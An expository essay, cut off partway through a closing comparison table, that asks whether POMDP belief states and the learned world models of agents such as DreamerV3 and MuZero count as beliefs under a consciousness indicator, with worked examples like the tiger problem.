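# Do POMDP belief states and learned world models amount to beliefs?

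## What the consciousness indicator asks for, and what engineers mean by a belief state

Many artificial agents can observe only part of their surroundings and keep an internal estimate of the rest. In its exact form, this estimate is a list of probabilities, one for each possible current state of the world, which engineers call a belief state. Some agents also learn a world model, a component that predicts what will follow from an action. Are these beliefs? Philosophers use "belief" to mean a mental state in which someone takes something to be so, in a way that can guide reasoning and action. A delivery robot's list of probabilities might be a modest case of belief in this sense, or it might only help the robot do one job and have nothing but the name in common with belief.

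The answer affects a proposed way of assessing machines for consciousness. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) derives fourteen "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness, and one of them requires a system that forms beliefs and acts on them. Many existing agents already have part of what this indicator requires if belief states count as beliefs, but the indicator is much harder to meet if belief takes more than that.

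Most of the agents in question come from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and collecting rewards. At each step the agent receives an input, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. The action also affects what the agent encounters next and which rewards it can still get, so a good learner has to weigh a small reward now against larger ones later. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its situation into an action. The value of a situation is the total reward the agent can expect from there on, usually discounted so that a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Model-free methods learn a policy or a set of values directly from experience, while model-based methods learn or use a world model to find them.

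### The theory behind the indicator

Butlin and colleagues adopt computational functionalism as a working hypothesis. This view, which many philosophers reject, holds that performing the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. If it is true, a theory of consciousness in brains has consequences for machines too, and researchers can check whether a machine performs the functions that matter on that theory. Each indicator is one of these functions. In August 2023 the group found no strong candidate for consciousness among existing systems, and no obvious barrier to building one. They treat the indicators as evidence rather than a pass mark, so a system with more of them is more likely to be conscious. The later article *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) also uses them to inform credences, or degrees of confidence, about particular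 systems. So even a clear finding that an agent has beliefs would only change how confident we should be that it is conscious.

The indicator about belief comes from perceptual reality monitoring theory, which Hakwan Lau developed and Michel summarizes in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. Neurons that normally signal a face or an edge can also fire when neither is present, because of random noise, an image held in memory, or an expectation that something will appear. A creature that believed every such signal would often be wrong. Proponents of the theory therefore posit a monitor between perception and thought. It uses cues such as how far a signal stands out from the usual noise to tag the signal as either a reliable reading of the world or something the brain produced by itself. Signals tagged as reliable go on to a general belief-formation system, and the person acquires a strong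 disposition to believe what they indicate. On this theory, a perceptual state is conscious when the monitor passes it on in this way. Michel calls the resulting dispositions stubborn because they persist despite contrary knowledge. Butlin and colleagues illustrate this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines still look unequal to people who know they are equal.

This theory of perception requires a system that forms beliefs because of how the monitor's tag gets its meaning. As Butlin and colleagues explain the idea, the tag, a number attached to a signal, means "real" only because the system as a whole tends to take the signal's content as real once the tag is there, and relies on it when choosing what to do. Lau has suggested that generative adversarial networks may have the kind of perception and the kind of monitoring that the theory requires. In these systems, one neural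 network produces synthetic data and a second learns to distinguish it from real data. But the second network's output serves to train the first, and neither network goes on to believe that a picture shows a dog, or to act as if a dog were there. Advocates of the theory therefore deny that current AI systems meet its conditions, and they insist that the monitor must feed a system for belief and rational decision.

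Butlin and colleagues turned this into the indicator HOT-3, named after "higher-order theory", the family of views on which a mental state is conscious when the subject in some way represents being in it. The first half of HOT-3 requires "agency guided by a general belief-formation and action selection system". The second half adds "a strong disposition to update beliefs in accordance with the outputs of metacognitive monitoring", which here means tagging signals as reliable or unreliable. Experiments can partly settle whether artificial agents discount unreliable evidence, but whether they meet the first half depends much more on what one takes a belief to be.

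The indicator's first requirement, agency, is easy for the systems at issue to meet. Butlin and colleagues say that reinforcement learning is arguably enough for agency, at least in the sense of learning from feedback and choosing outputs to pursue goals. They include model-free systems because these are also sensitive to how their outputs lead to later inputs and rewards, even without an explicit model of the connection. Whether a system meets the indicator therefore depends mainly on what "general" and "belief" require.

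### A demanding reading and a lenient one

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* contains two accounts of what would satisfy those words, some twenty pages apart, and they pull in different directions.

When Butlin and colleagues derive HOT-3, they report what the theory's advocates think believing is. On this view, to rely on a perceptual content is to believe it, and belief belongs to a system with "a holistic character", in which any belief can in principle be used to examine any other or to work out what to do. Philosophers have independent arguments for this kind of holism, but Butlin and colleagues present it as part of the advocates' view. Michel similarly imagines a robot with colour sensors, a monitor, and "a general, rational belief formation system". The robot can report that it knows nothing red is present but still feels the urge to believe that something red is there. To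 report this, it must compare what its sensors indicate with what it has learned some other way, and notice that the two conflict. Michel describes in some detail how the monitor would work, but takes for granted the belief system that makes this comparison possible.

Butlin and colleagues give the lenient account when they consider how one might build all this. They sketch a network that receives percepts already multiplied by their "real" tags. The network cannot alter the tags, so it cannot reason a percept away, which reproduces the stubbornness. They concede that this sketch addresses the strong disposition in HOT-3 but not the generality of the belief system. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to form beliefs, but Butlin and colleagues say one plausible necessary condition is instrumental reasoning (roughly, working out which action would serve a goal) that leads the system to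 select an action. They add that this condition "may be sufficient in this context".

Suppose a robot delivering parcels in an office building estimates that it is on the fourth floor, predicts that the corridor on its left leads to the lift, and turns left because the parcel has to go to the sixth floor. On the lenient account, that is probably enough to count as having a belief. The demanding account also requires that the robot be able to use the same estimate for more than steering, such as working out whether its wheel sensor has gone wrong, whether the person who addressed the parcel made a mistake, or whether the building's map is out of date.

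Both statements are hedged. The holism holds "in principle", which allows for the fact that people often fail to connect their beliefs. The lenient condition only "may" suffice. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions of indicators contain ambiguities, and that removing them would mean going well beyond what the theories claim and what the available evidence supports.

The demanding reading is more likely to be what the theory's advocates had in mind, since it reports their view of belief, while the lenient one is a remark about implementation with little argument behind it. But the theory's reasons for including a believer do not obviously require so much. Something has to rely on the tags, and a simple animal does that if it flees from whatever its monitor tags as real and ignores the rest. It is hard to see why the tags would mean less in that animal just because it cannot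 also use the sight of a hawk to revise its views about the weather. So neither reading can be ruled out from the start, and anyone assessing a particular agent has to state which one they are using.

### A world the agent cannot fully see

Under either reading, we need to know what an agent's estimate of its situation contains and how that estimate leads to an action. In one case, engineers can write both down completely.

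Engineers begin with an agent that can see the state of the world. A Markov decision process consists of a set $S$ of possible states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ that gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and the chosen action. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent doesn't see the state but receives an observation from a set $\Omega$. An observation function $O(s',a,o)$ gives the probability of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, illustrates the difference with a borrowed picture. In the fully visible case, a frog jumps from lily pad to lily pad. In a POMDP, fog covers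 the pond, and the frog is no longer sure which pad it is sitting on.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) applied the POMDP framework from operations research to problems in AI. Their example in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* is a robot in a large office building. Its movements sometimes overshoot, and some corridors look like corners. After a while it might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. A single best guess would lose that information, and so would an average position with a margin of error, which would put the robot somewhere between floors. They therefore split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains a probability for every state in $S$, and a policy, which maps those probabilities to an action. The list of probabilities is the belief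 state, written $b$, where $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$.

The estimator's rule, which engineers call a filter, takes the old belief state $b$, the action $a$ and the new observation $o$, and returns the new belief state $b'$:

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s \in S} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

This update predicts the effect of the agent's action, then applies Bayes' rule to correct the prediction using the observation. The sum in the numerator is the prediction. For each state $s$ the agent might have been in, it multiplies the probability $b(s)$ of having been there by the probability $T(s,a,s')$ that the action led from there to $s'$. Adding up these products gives the probability of now being in $s'$ before the agent has looked. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ corrects the prediction, raising or lowering it according to how well $s'$ would explain the observation. The denominator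 is the overall probability of getting that observation. It is the same for every $s'$, so dividing by it only makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues run the filter on a corridor of four squares. The third square is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. A move east or west succeeds nine times out of ten and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that walks into a wall stays put. At the start the agent is equally likely to be in any of the three ordinary squares, so the belief state is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). When the agent moves east, the prediction step puts a third of the probability on the goal square, mostly because an agent in the second square would probably have arrived there. The agent does not see the goal, so the correction step reduces that entry to zero, and rescaling gives (0.1, 0.45, 0, 0.45).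 After another move east, again without seeing the goal, the belief state is (0.1, 0.164, 0, 0.736). Because the agent has moved east twice without seeing the goal, it probably started in the fourth square and is still there, against the east wall.

Monahan calls this list of probabilities the "information vector", while Kaelbling and colleagues speak of belief states, degrees of belief, and the agent's subjective probability about the state of the world. The formulas, including the updating rule, are the same under either name, so any case for calling the list a real belief has to rest on what it does.

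### Why the list is enough for acting well

A belief state makes it unnecessary to remember past actions and observations. Suppose two agents with different histories have reached the same belief state in the same POMDP. For any action, the expected immediate reward is the same for both, because it is the sum of $b(s)R(s,a)$ over all states and depends on the past only through $b$. The probability of each possible next observation is also the same for both. If they then take the same action and receive the same observation, the filter gives them the same new belief state. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so a plan that is best for one agent is best for the other. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

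Monahan credits Striebel with the proof for a wide class of control problems, and notes that Åström (1965) formulated problems of the same kind at about the same time in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) gives the modern statement of the result, which is that the value of taking an action after some history depends on that history only through the belief state computed from it.

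One can therefore treat the belief state as the state of an ordinary, fully visible decision process, and look for a policy over belief states. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, showed that with finitely many decisions left, the best attainable payoff is a convex function of the probabilities, made up of flat pieces. A complete plan says what to do now and what to do after each possible observation. It has some expected payoff in each state of the world, and its payoff under uncertainty is the average of these, weighted by the belief state. Plotted against the probabilities, that average is a straight line (or, with more states, a flat surface). The best attainable payoff at each belief state is the height of whichever plan is highest there. The upper edge of a set of such lines bends upward towards the ends,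 where the agent is nearly sure of the state, and sags in the middle, where it is not. Because of this shape, information can raise the agent's expected payoff. A POMDP agent has no separate category of actions for finding things out. It asks the way or reads a sign when the expected gain from being less uncertain is greater than the payoff it gives up to do so.

Kaelbling and colleagues remark that, oddly, the agent in this construction appears to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good state. They explain that the estimator works from a correct model of the world, so its probabilities are the true ones and the expected reward is the true expected reward. This explanation is sound as far as it goes, but it relies on the framework's strong assumptions. Monahan stresses that in a POMDP all the elements of the decision process are known in advance, and the agent finds out only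 the current state. If $T$ or $O$ is wrong, the filter still produces confident probabilities from the wrong numbers, unless the engineer included the possible errors among the states in $S$. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that computing the exact belief state requires the model, which a learning agent usually lacks, and is generally intractable when the state space is large or continuous.

The exact belief state fits HOT-3 in some respects but not others. It is fully holistic within $S$, since a single observation can change every entry, and the agent uses the same list to choose every action. But it represents only which member of a fixed set is the current state. How the world works and what things are worth are specified in $T$, $O$ and $R$, which observations don't change. The algorithms of Kaelbling and colleagues also treat states as an unstructured list, which they acknowledge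 as a weakness. "Fourth floor, northeast corner" and "seventh floor, northeast corner" are separate items, and the list doesn't record that both are in the northeast corner.

### The tiger problem

The standard small example, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, has two states, one for each door the tiger could be behind. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives +10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening does not move the tiger, and the agent hears it on the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem starts again with the tiger behind a random door.

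At the start, the probability that the tiger is on the left is 0.5. The agent listens and hears it on the left. Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the probabilities unchanged. The correction step then gives the left state 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right state 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives a probability of 0.85 for the left. A second sound from the left gives 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 for the left and 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225 for the right, and dividing by their sum, 0.745, raises the probability for the left to about 0.97.

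If $p$ is the probability that the tiger is on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected payoff of $10p - 100(1-p)$.

| Sounds heard, all from the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected payoff of the right-hand door | Expected payoff of the left-hand door |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 | −45 |
| one | 0.85 | −6.5 | −83.5 |
| two | 0.97 | about +6.7 | about −96.7 |

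The most probable state is the same after one sound as after two, so an agent that kept only its best guess, "the tiger is on the left", could not tell the two situations apart. Yet the expected reward for opening the right-hand door is negative after one sound and positive after two. It changes sign when the probability that the tiger is on the left reaches 10/11, or about 0.91. For this reason, Kaelbling and colleagues reject the best guess as a state estimate and hold that an agent has to take its own degree of uncertainty into account to act effectively.

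Even when opening a door has a positive expected reward, whether the agent should open it depends on how many decisions it has left and how heavily it discounts later rewards. Suppose it has heard two sounds from the left and has exactly two decisions left, with no discounting. If it opens the right-hand door now, its expected reward is 6.7. The tiger then moves to a random door, and the best remaining move is to listen, for a reward of −1, which brings the total to 5.7. If the agent listens first, it will probably hear the tiger on the left a third time and can then open the right-hand door with better than 99% confidence. If it hears the tiger on the right instead, its confidence falls back to 0.85 and it should leave the doors shut. On average, listening first is worth about 6.6, compared with 5.7 for opening the door now. The same belief state of 0.97 can therefore lead to different actions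 depending on the agent's situation, much as a person's belief that it will rain leads to different behaviour on different days.

The example also makes it hard to infer beliefs from behaviour, because an agent can act optimally in it without representing probabilities. Each sound from the left multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and each sound from the right divides them by the same amount, so one of each cancels out. The agent therefore needs to track only how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other, which it can do with a counter. Kaelbling and colleagues show that many POMDPs have optimal policies that fit in a small graph of this kind. Each node specifies an action, each observation points to the next node, and the agent only has to remember its current node. The size of the graph depends on the quality of the evidence. When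 they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65%, the graph for the tiger problem grew considerably. At that accuracy, two sounds from the same side raise the probability that the tiger is there only to about 0.78, so the agent has to keep a longer count.

An agent that runs on the graph takes the same actions as one that computes the belief state, but the number 0.97 appears nowhere in it. Kaelbling and colleagues still call the current node "a sufficient representation of the current belief". Someone who thinks an agent must be able to put a belief to other uses will be less willing to accept this, because a node in a graph compiled for two doors and a tiger is of no use for anything else. Watching the agent at the doors will not reveal which of the two designs it has. If an engineer wrote the program by hand, one can find out by reading the code. A neural network that has learned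 the task by trial and error comes with no such description, so researchers have to examine it to discover what it carries from one step to the next.

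## How recurrent agents, Dreamer and MuZero estimate their situation and choose actions

The designers of a neural network still decide what it learns to predict and whether the agent uses those predictions before it acts. One agent learns to predict only reward, while another learns to predict the next camera image. Some agents compare possible futures before every move, while others do so only during training and then act by a learned rule.

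The exact planner from the tiger problem is a good baseline because an engineer can write down every part of it. The deep recurrent Q-network, Dreamer and MuZero replace different parts with learned ones.

### The exact planner

An exact POMDP planner learns nothing. The engineer supplies the transition, observation and reward functions, and the filter keeps the belief state $b$ up to date. What remains is to find the value $V(b)$ of each belief state, which satisfies

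$$V(b) = \max_{a}\Big[\sum_{s} b(s)R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{o} \Pr(o \mid a,b)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the belief state that the filter would return after action $a$ and observation $o$. The first sum is the reward the agent expects right away. The second goes through everything it might observe next and averages the values of the resulting belief states.

In the tiger problem, the agent that had heard two sounds and had two decisions left did better to listen again than to open the door. This advantage comes entirely from the sum over observations. An agent that listened and then opened the right-hand door whatever it heard would do no better than one that opened it at once, so listening helps only because the agent can act differently after different sounds.

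The planner usually does this work before the agent takes its first step, and stores the result as a finite set of plans. To act, the agent updates $b$ and takes the first action of the stored plan that is best for $b$, without comparing the possible futures again. The planner can instead run the recursion a few steps forward from the current belief state each time the agent has to act.

Neither version is practical for a video game. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, point out that 128 bytes of memory fully describe the state of a game on the Atari 2600 console. That is 1,024 bits, which allow about $10^{308}$ settings. Most never occur in play, but a filter still could not store a probability for each one.

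### A recurrent network that learns only values

The deep recurrent Q-network does without a model altogether. It extends the deep Q-network, a model-free agent for Atari games. A Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, is the total discounted reward to expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The network outputs one Q-value for each action, and training reduces the squared error

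$$\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big)^2$$

Here $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\hat{Q}$ is an older copy of the network, which the training program refreshes every 10,000 updates. The target therefore combines a real reward with the network's earlier estimate. In Pong, winning a point first raises the value of the stroke that won it, and over many updates the increase spreads back to the movements that brought the paddle into position.

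The original deep Q-network receives the last four screens at once, because a single screen shows where a ball is but not where it is going. Hausknecht and Stone gave their network one screen at a time. Three convolutional layers pick out visual patterns in the screen and pass the result to a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer. The LSTM computes a new hidden state, which is a vector of numbers, from the previous hidden state and the latest screen. A final layer turns the LSTM's output into Q-values.

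Training propagates the error back through the last ten time steps and adjusts how the LSTM updates its hidden state. The LSTM learns to keep information that makes the Q-values more accurate. The loss contains no term for the ball's position, its speed, or the next screen. Hausknecht and Stone say that recurrence helps the network estimate the underlying state of the game. This is plausible, but any such estimate is a by-product of predicting value.

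Flickering Pong, in which each screen has a 50% chance of being blank, was built to test the network's memory. The network played it well when given one screen at a time. The sequences of screens that most strongly activated three sample LSTM units showed the agent missing the ball for one unit, the ball bouncing off a paddle for another, and the ball bouncing off a wall for the third. These sequences suggest that the hidden state tracks events in the game, but they do not establish that the choice of action depends on those units.

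On nine ordinary Atari games, the recurrent network did about as well on average as Hausknecht and Stone's own version of the deep Q-network. It scored much higher on Frostbite (2,875 against 519) but much lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923). Hausknecht and Stone also tested both networks on flickering versions of all nine games after training them on complete screens. The recurrent network kept more of its original score at every level of flicker.

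To choose an action, the agent feeds the new screen into the network, updates the hidden state and takes the action with the highest Q-value. The network gives a Q-value for moving the paddle up, but it has no output for where the paddle or the ball would then be.

### What Dreamer's world model learns

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the third generation, DreamerV3. In addition to the world model, it has a network called the critic, which estimates the value of each predicted outcome, and another called the actor, which chooses what to do.

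The world model is a recurrent state-space model, which represents the agent's situation in two parts. The deterministic part, $h_t$, is the hidden state of a recurrent network, much like the one in the deep recurrent Q-network. The stochastic part, $z_t$, is a random sample from probabilities that the model computes at each step. With $x_t$ for the sensory input and $a_t$ for the action, the updates are

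$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The first equation carries forward information about the past, including the agent's last action. The second gives the prior, a prediction of the stochastic part before the new input arrives. The third gives the posterior, which the model computes using that input. In the DreamerV3 setup that *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) uses, the stochastic part consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. The prior assigns a probability to each value of each variable, and the posterior revises these probabilities after the input arrives. The designers don't assign meanings to the variables, so what the values come to represent depends on training.

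This resembles the predict-and-correct cycle of the POMDP filter, but Dreamer does not apply Bayes' rule. A network takes $h_t$ and the image as input and directly outputs the posterior probabilities. The agent then draws one sample and passes it to the next step, so researchers have to test whether the latent state still amounts to a distribution over states of the world.

Three losses train the world model together. The prediction loss penalises errors in reconstructing the input $x_t$ from the two-part state, and in predicting the reward and whether the episode will continue. The other two losses use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The dynamics loss moves the prior towards the posterior, so that the model gets better at predicting the next input. The representation loss, which has a tenth of the weight, moves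 the posterior towards the prior so that the model encodes its inputs in a form it can predict.

The KL losses alone could produce a state that is easy to predict because it contains no information. To prevent this, the losses have no effect when the divergence is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). Suppose the prior gives each of two answers to one question a probability of one half, and the image settles which is right. The divergence is then about 0.7 nats, so if the image didn't change the probabilities for any other question on the form, neither KL loss would change the weights.

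Most of the information in DreamerV3's internal state comes from learning to reconstruct its inputs. Hafner and colleagues used 14 tasks to test versions of DreamerV3 in which either the reward and value predictions or the reconstruction could no longer shape the internal state. Performance depended mainly on reconstruction. The deep recurrent Q-network doesn't reconstruct its inputs, so only reward prediction shapes its hidden state. DreamerV3's model can also predict for some time without new images. Given five images of a maze or a walking robot and the actions that followed, it predicted the next 45 frames.

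### Dreamer imagines during training and acts without planning

The actor and critic learn from the world model's predictions. Training starts from states the model has encoded from stored experience. The actor picks an action, the recurrent network computes the next $h$, and the prior supplies a $z$, because there is no new image from which to form a posterior. The reward predictor estimates the reward, and the process repeats for 16 steps. *DreamTest* (2026) notes that this process, called imagination, needs no new observations from the environment. It also doesn't need to generate images, because the actor and critic work on the latent states themselves.

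Sixteen steps are too few for a task whose reward comes minutes later, so the critic estimates what lies beyond them. At each imagined step $t$, its training target is

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\,c_t\,\big[\lambda\,G_{t+1} + (1-\lambda)\,v_t\big]$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $v_t$ the critic's own estimate, and $c_t$ is zero if the episode ends. The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight goes to the rewards further along the imagined sequence, as against the critic's estimate. At the last imagined step the critic's estimate stands in for everything that follows. The actor's update then makes an action more probable if its imagined return was higher than the critic expected, and less probable if it was lower. A small bonus for randomness keeps the actor trying alternatives. The critic also gets some training on stored real sequences, at a lower weight.

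When DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it updates $h_t$, forms the posterior from the current image, and samples an action from the actor. The preprint *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes this as acting "without lookahead planning". The agent does not generate imagined futures or compare actions by their consequences. The reward predictor, image decoder and prior have no role in the choice. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) also distinguishes Dreamer's inference for acting from its inference for imagination, and notes that both use the same policy.

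The actor can therefore lose the ability to perform a task that the world model still supports. *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets* (2026) describes agents that learned four tasks in succession and lost the ability to perform one of them. The researchers froze the world model and retrained only the actor, using sequences the model imagined and no new experience. When the actor learned to imitate imagined sequences that the researchers' method had graded, it recovered the lost task in all three runs, within 2,000 to 7,500 updates. Dreamer's usual reinforcement learning in imagination failed in all three, even after 20,000 updates. Three runs is a small sample, but the successful recoveries had to draw on something in the frozen model.

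DreamerV3 performs well without planning at decision time. Across more than 150 tasks, it matched or beat specialised algorithms on most benchmarks while using one set of training settings. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples or a designed sequence of lessons. Getting a diamond involves finding or making 12 items in sequence, and each game takes place in a newly generated world. All ten training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps.

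### Dreamer 4 and the successors of 2026

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) replaced most of these components in Dreamer 4 but kept the division between imagining and acting. The new world model is a transformer, the kind of network used in large language models. One part compresses video frames into lists of numbers. Another predicts the next frame's list from the earlier frames and the player's actions, by refining random noise in four passes. The model has a window of 192 frames, or 9.6 seconds of play, in place of a recurrent hidden state.

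Dreamer 4 learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never touched the game during training. Training had three phases:

1. The world model learned to predict the videos.
2. The researchers added inputs that name one of 20 tasks, and the network learned to predict the human players' actions and the rewards for that task.
3. They froze the transformer and improved the policy by reinforcement learning on imagined sequences.

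The added task inputs receive information from all parts of the world model but send none back, so the task can affect the model's predictions only through the agent's actions. Hafner and colleagues did this to stop the model from confusing the effects of an action with the effects of having a goal. The design prevents something like wishful thinking, in which an agent's goals directly change its predictions.

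The trained agent made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of hour-long episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent had obtained a diamond by learning from recordings alone. A fixed sequence of prompts specified each task, so the agent did not have to work out the order of steps.

The researchers also tested Dreamer 4's world model separately by having a person play inside it. The player could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, compared with 5 of 16 in the best competing model. When only 100 of the 2,541 hours of training video included a record of the player's actions, the model still reached 85% or more of the fully labelled version's accuracy in responding to actions, depending on the measure. Its memory is weak. Scenes stay consistent only within the 9.6-second window, and items in the player's inventory sometimes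 become unclear or change.

Work in 2026 has mostly changed how the world model learns its states. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) removes the image decoder from DreamerV3 and trains the latent state to match a compressed code of the current image. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains the model to predict the code of the next image, and reports higher scores than DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer on four tasks in simulated rooms. *Dreamer-CDP* (2026) also drops reconstruction. It keeps the recurrent network, which it describes as essential for partial observability, and finds that the KL losses alone do not produce a good world model. Rebuilding every pixel therefore seems optional, although the latent state still needs some training target that comes from the observations. The memory does not have to be the usual kind of recurrent network either. *Encoding Memory in World Models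 with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares Dreamer agents built on a recurrent network, a transformer and a structured state-space model.

### MuZero searches before every move

MuZero does plan when it acts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, developed it from AlphaZero, a program that searched through possible moves with the rules of the game built in. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules, made up of three functions:

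$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad \mathbf{p}^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

MuZero's representation function $h$ turns recent observations into a hidden state. For Go, these are the last eight board positions, and for Atari, the last 32 screens with the actions that led to them. The dynamics function $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function $f$ takes any hidden state and returns a value $v$ and a policy $\mathbf{p}$, which gives a probability for each action.

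At every turn MuZero builds a tree of possible futures by Monte Carlo tree search. The current hidden state is the root, and each simulation follows a path down from it, at every node choosing the action $a$ that maximises

$$Q_a + C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1+n_a}, \qquad C = 1.25 + \log\frac{n+19{,}653}{19{,}652}$$

$Q_a$ is the average value found so far after action $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $P_a$ is the probability that $f$ gave that action. $n_a$ is the number of times the search has tried $a$ at this node, and $n$ is the total number of tries for all actions there. The factor $C$ stays close to 1.25 at ordinary search sizes. The second term is a bonus for actions that $f$ gave a high probability and that the search has seldom tried.

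Suppose that the search has tried three moves 16 times in total:

| Move | Times tried | Average value $Q$ | Probability $P$ from $f$ | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The next simulation explores B, even though A has the better average. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A.

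When a path reaches an action that the search has not yet tried from that state, $g$ computes the new hidden state and $f$ evaluates it. The search then updates the averages and counts along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari. It then picks its real move at random, with probabilities that depend on how often the search tried each move at the root.

In training, MuZero encodes the starting point of a stretch of past play with $h$, then applies $g$ five times using the recorded actions. At each step, the loss compares the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets. The reward target is the reward the agent received. The value target is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the sum of the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of what comes after. The policy target is the share of simulations that the search gave to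 each move, so $f$ gradually learns to predict the search's result without running the search.

MuZero's loss doesn't require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state has "no semantics of environment state attached to it". Researchers call a model value-equivalent if it gets values right for some set of policies, even if it gets other things wrong. MuZero's model is only loosely tied to the game. The program rules out illegal moves only at the root of the search tree, and the search can continue past the end of a game, where the network has learned to keep predicting the same value. Even so, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go, matched it at chess and shogi, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

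He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, note that MuZero was designed for fully observable, deterministic environments. Its dynamics function returns exactly one next state for each action. Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events to future work and said that their method does not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. In the tiger problem, an exact planner's tree forks after "listen", with one branch for each sound. MuZero's tree would have a single node there, so it could not represent the plan "listen, then open the door on the other side from the sound". Listening is useful only because it allows this plan, and the plan's benefit would have to come from MuZero's learned value estimates. Dreamer's imagined sequences fork because two samples from the same prior can differ, and the actor can learn to respond to each.

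### Planning during training and planning at the time of the decision

*World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the contrast between Dreamer and MuZero as a trade-off. Dreamer computes imagined futures in advance and compresses the results into a policy, while MuZero searches for a good action when it needs one. The exact planner is closer to Dreamer because it stores its plans, although it has the most explicit state estimate of all these systems.

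The same world model can be used to plan or to train a policy. *LaLa-World* (2026) lists PlaNet, a forerunner of Dreamer, among the agents that plan in a learned latent space, while Dreamer uses its latent space to train a policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) adds planning to a Dreamer agent. The policy proposes a sequence of actions, and the planner makes several noisy copies of it. For each copy, the world model predicts the resulting states, rewards and values, and the planner adjusts the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return. The agent performs the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

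MuZero can also be run without search. With a single simulation per move, it acts on the policy from $f$ alone, and Schrittwieser and colleagues found that it still performed well on Atari. More search helped a little, up to about 100 simulations. They suggest that the policy had absorbed the benefits of search by the end of training. But in Go, MuZero kept improving with up to ten seconds of search per move, a hundred times more than in training. Jinke He and colleagues cite earlier work in which search at test time added little in most domains. In their own agents, however, on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, search did substantially better than the policy alone throughout training. They caution that some of the improvement may come from the value network and not from the model's predictions.

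Planning at decision time does not guarantee better play. DreamerV3 outscored MuZero on the Atari benchmark without search and with a fraction of the computation. A high score therefore does not show whether an agent compared the consequences of its actions before choosing.

| Agent | Explicit distribution over present states | Learned dynamics | Planning at decision time | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
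| Exact POMDP planner | Yes, one probability for every state | No, the engineer supplies them | Usually none: it looks up plans computed in advance | None |
| Deep recurrent Q-network | No, a hidden vector | No | No | Reward, through errors in predicted value |
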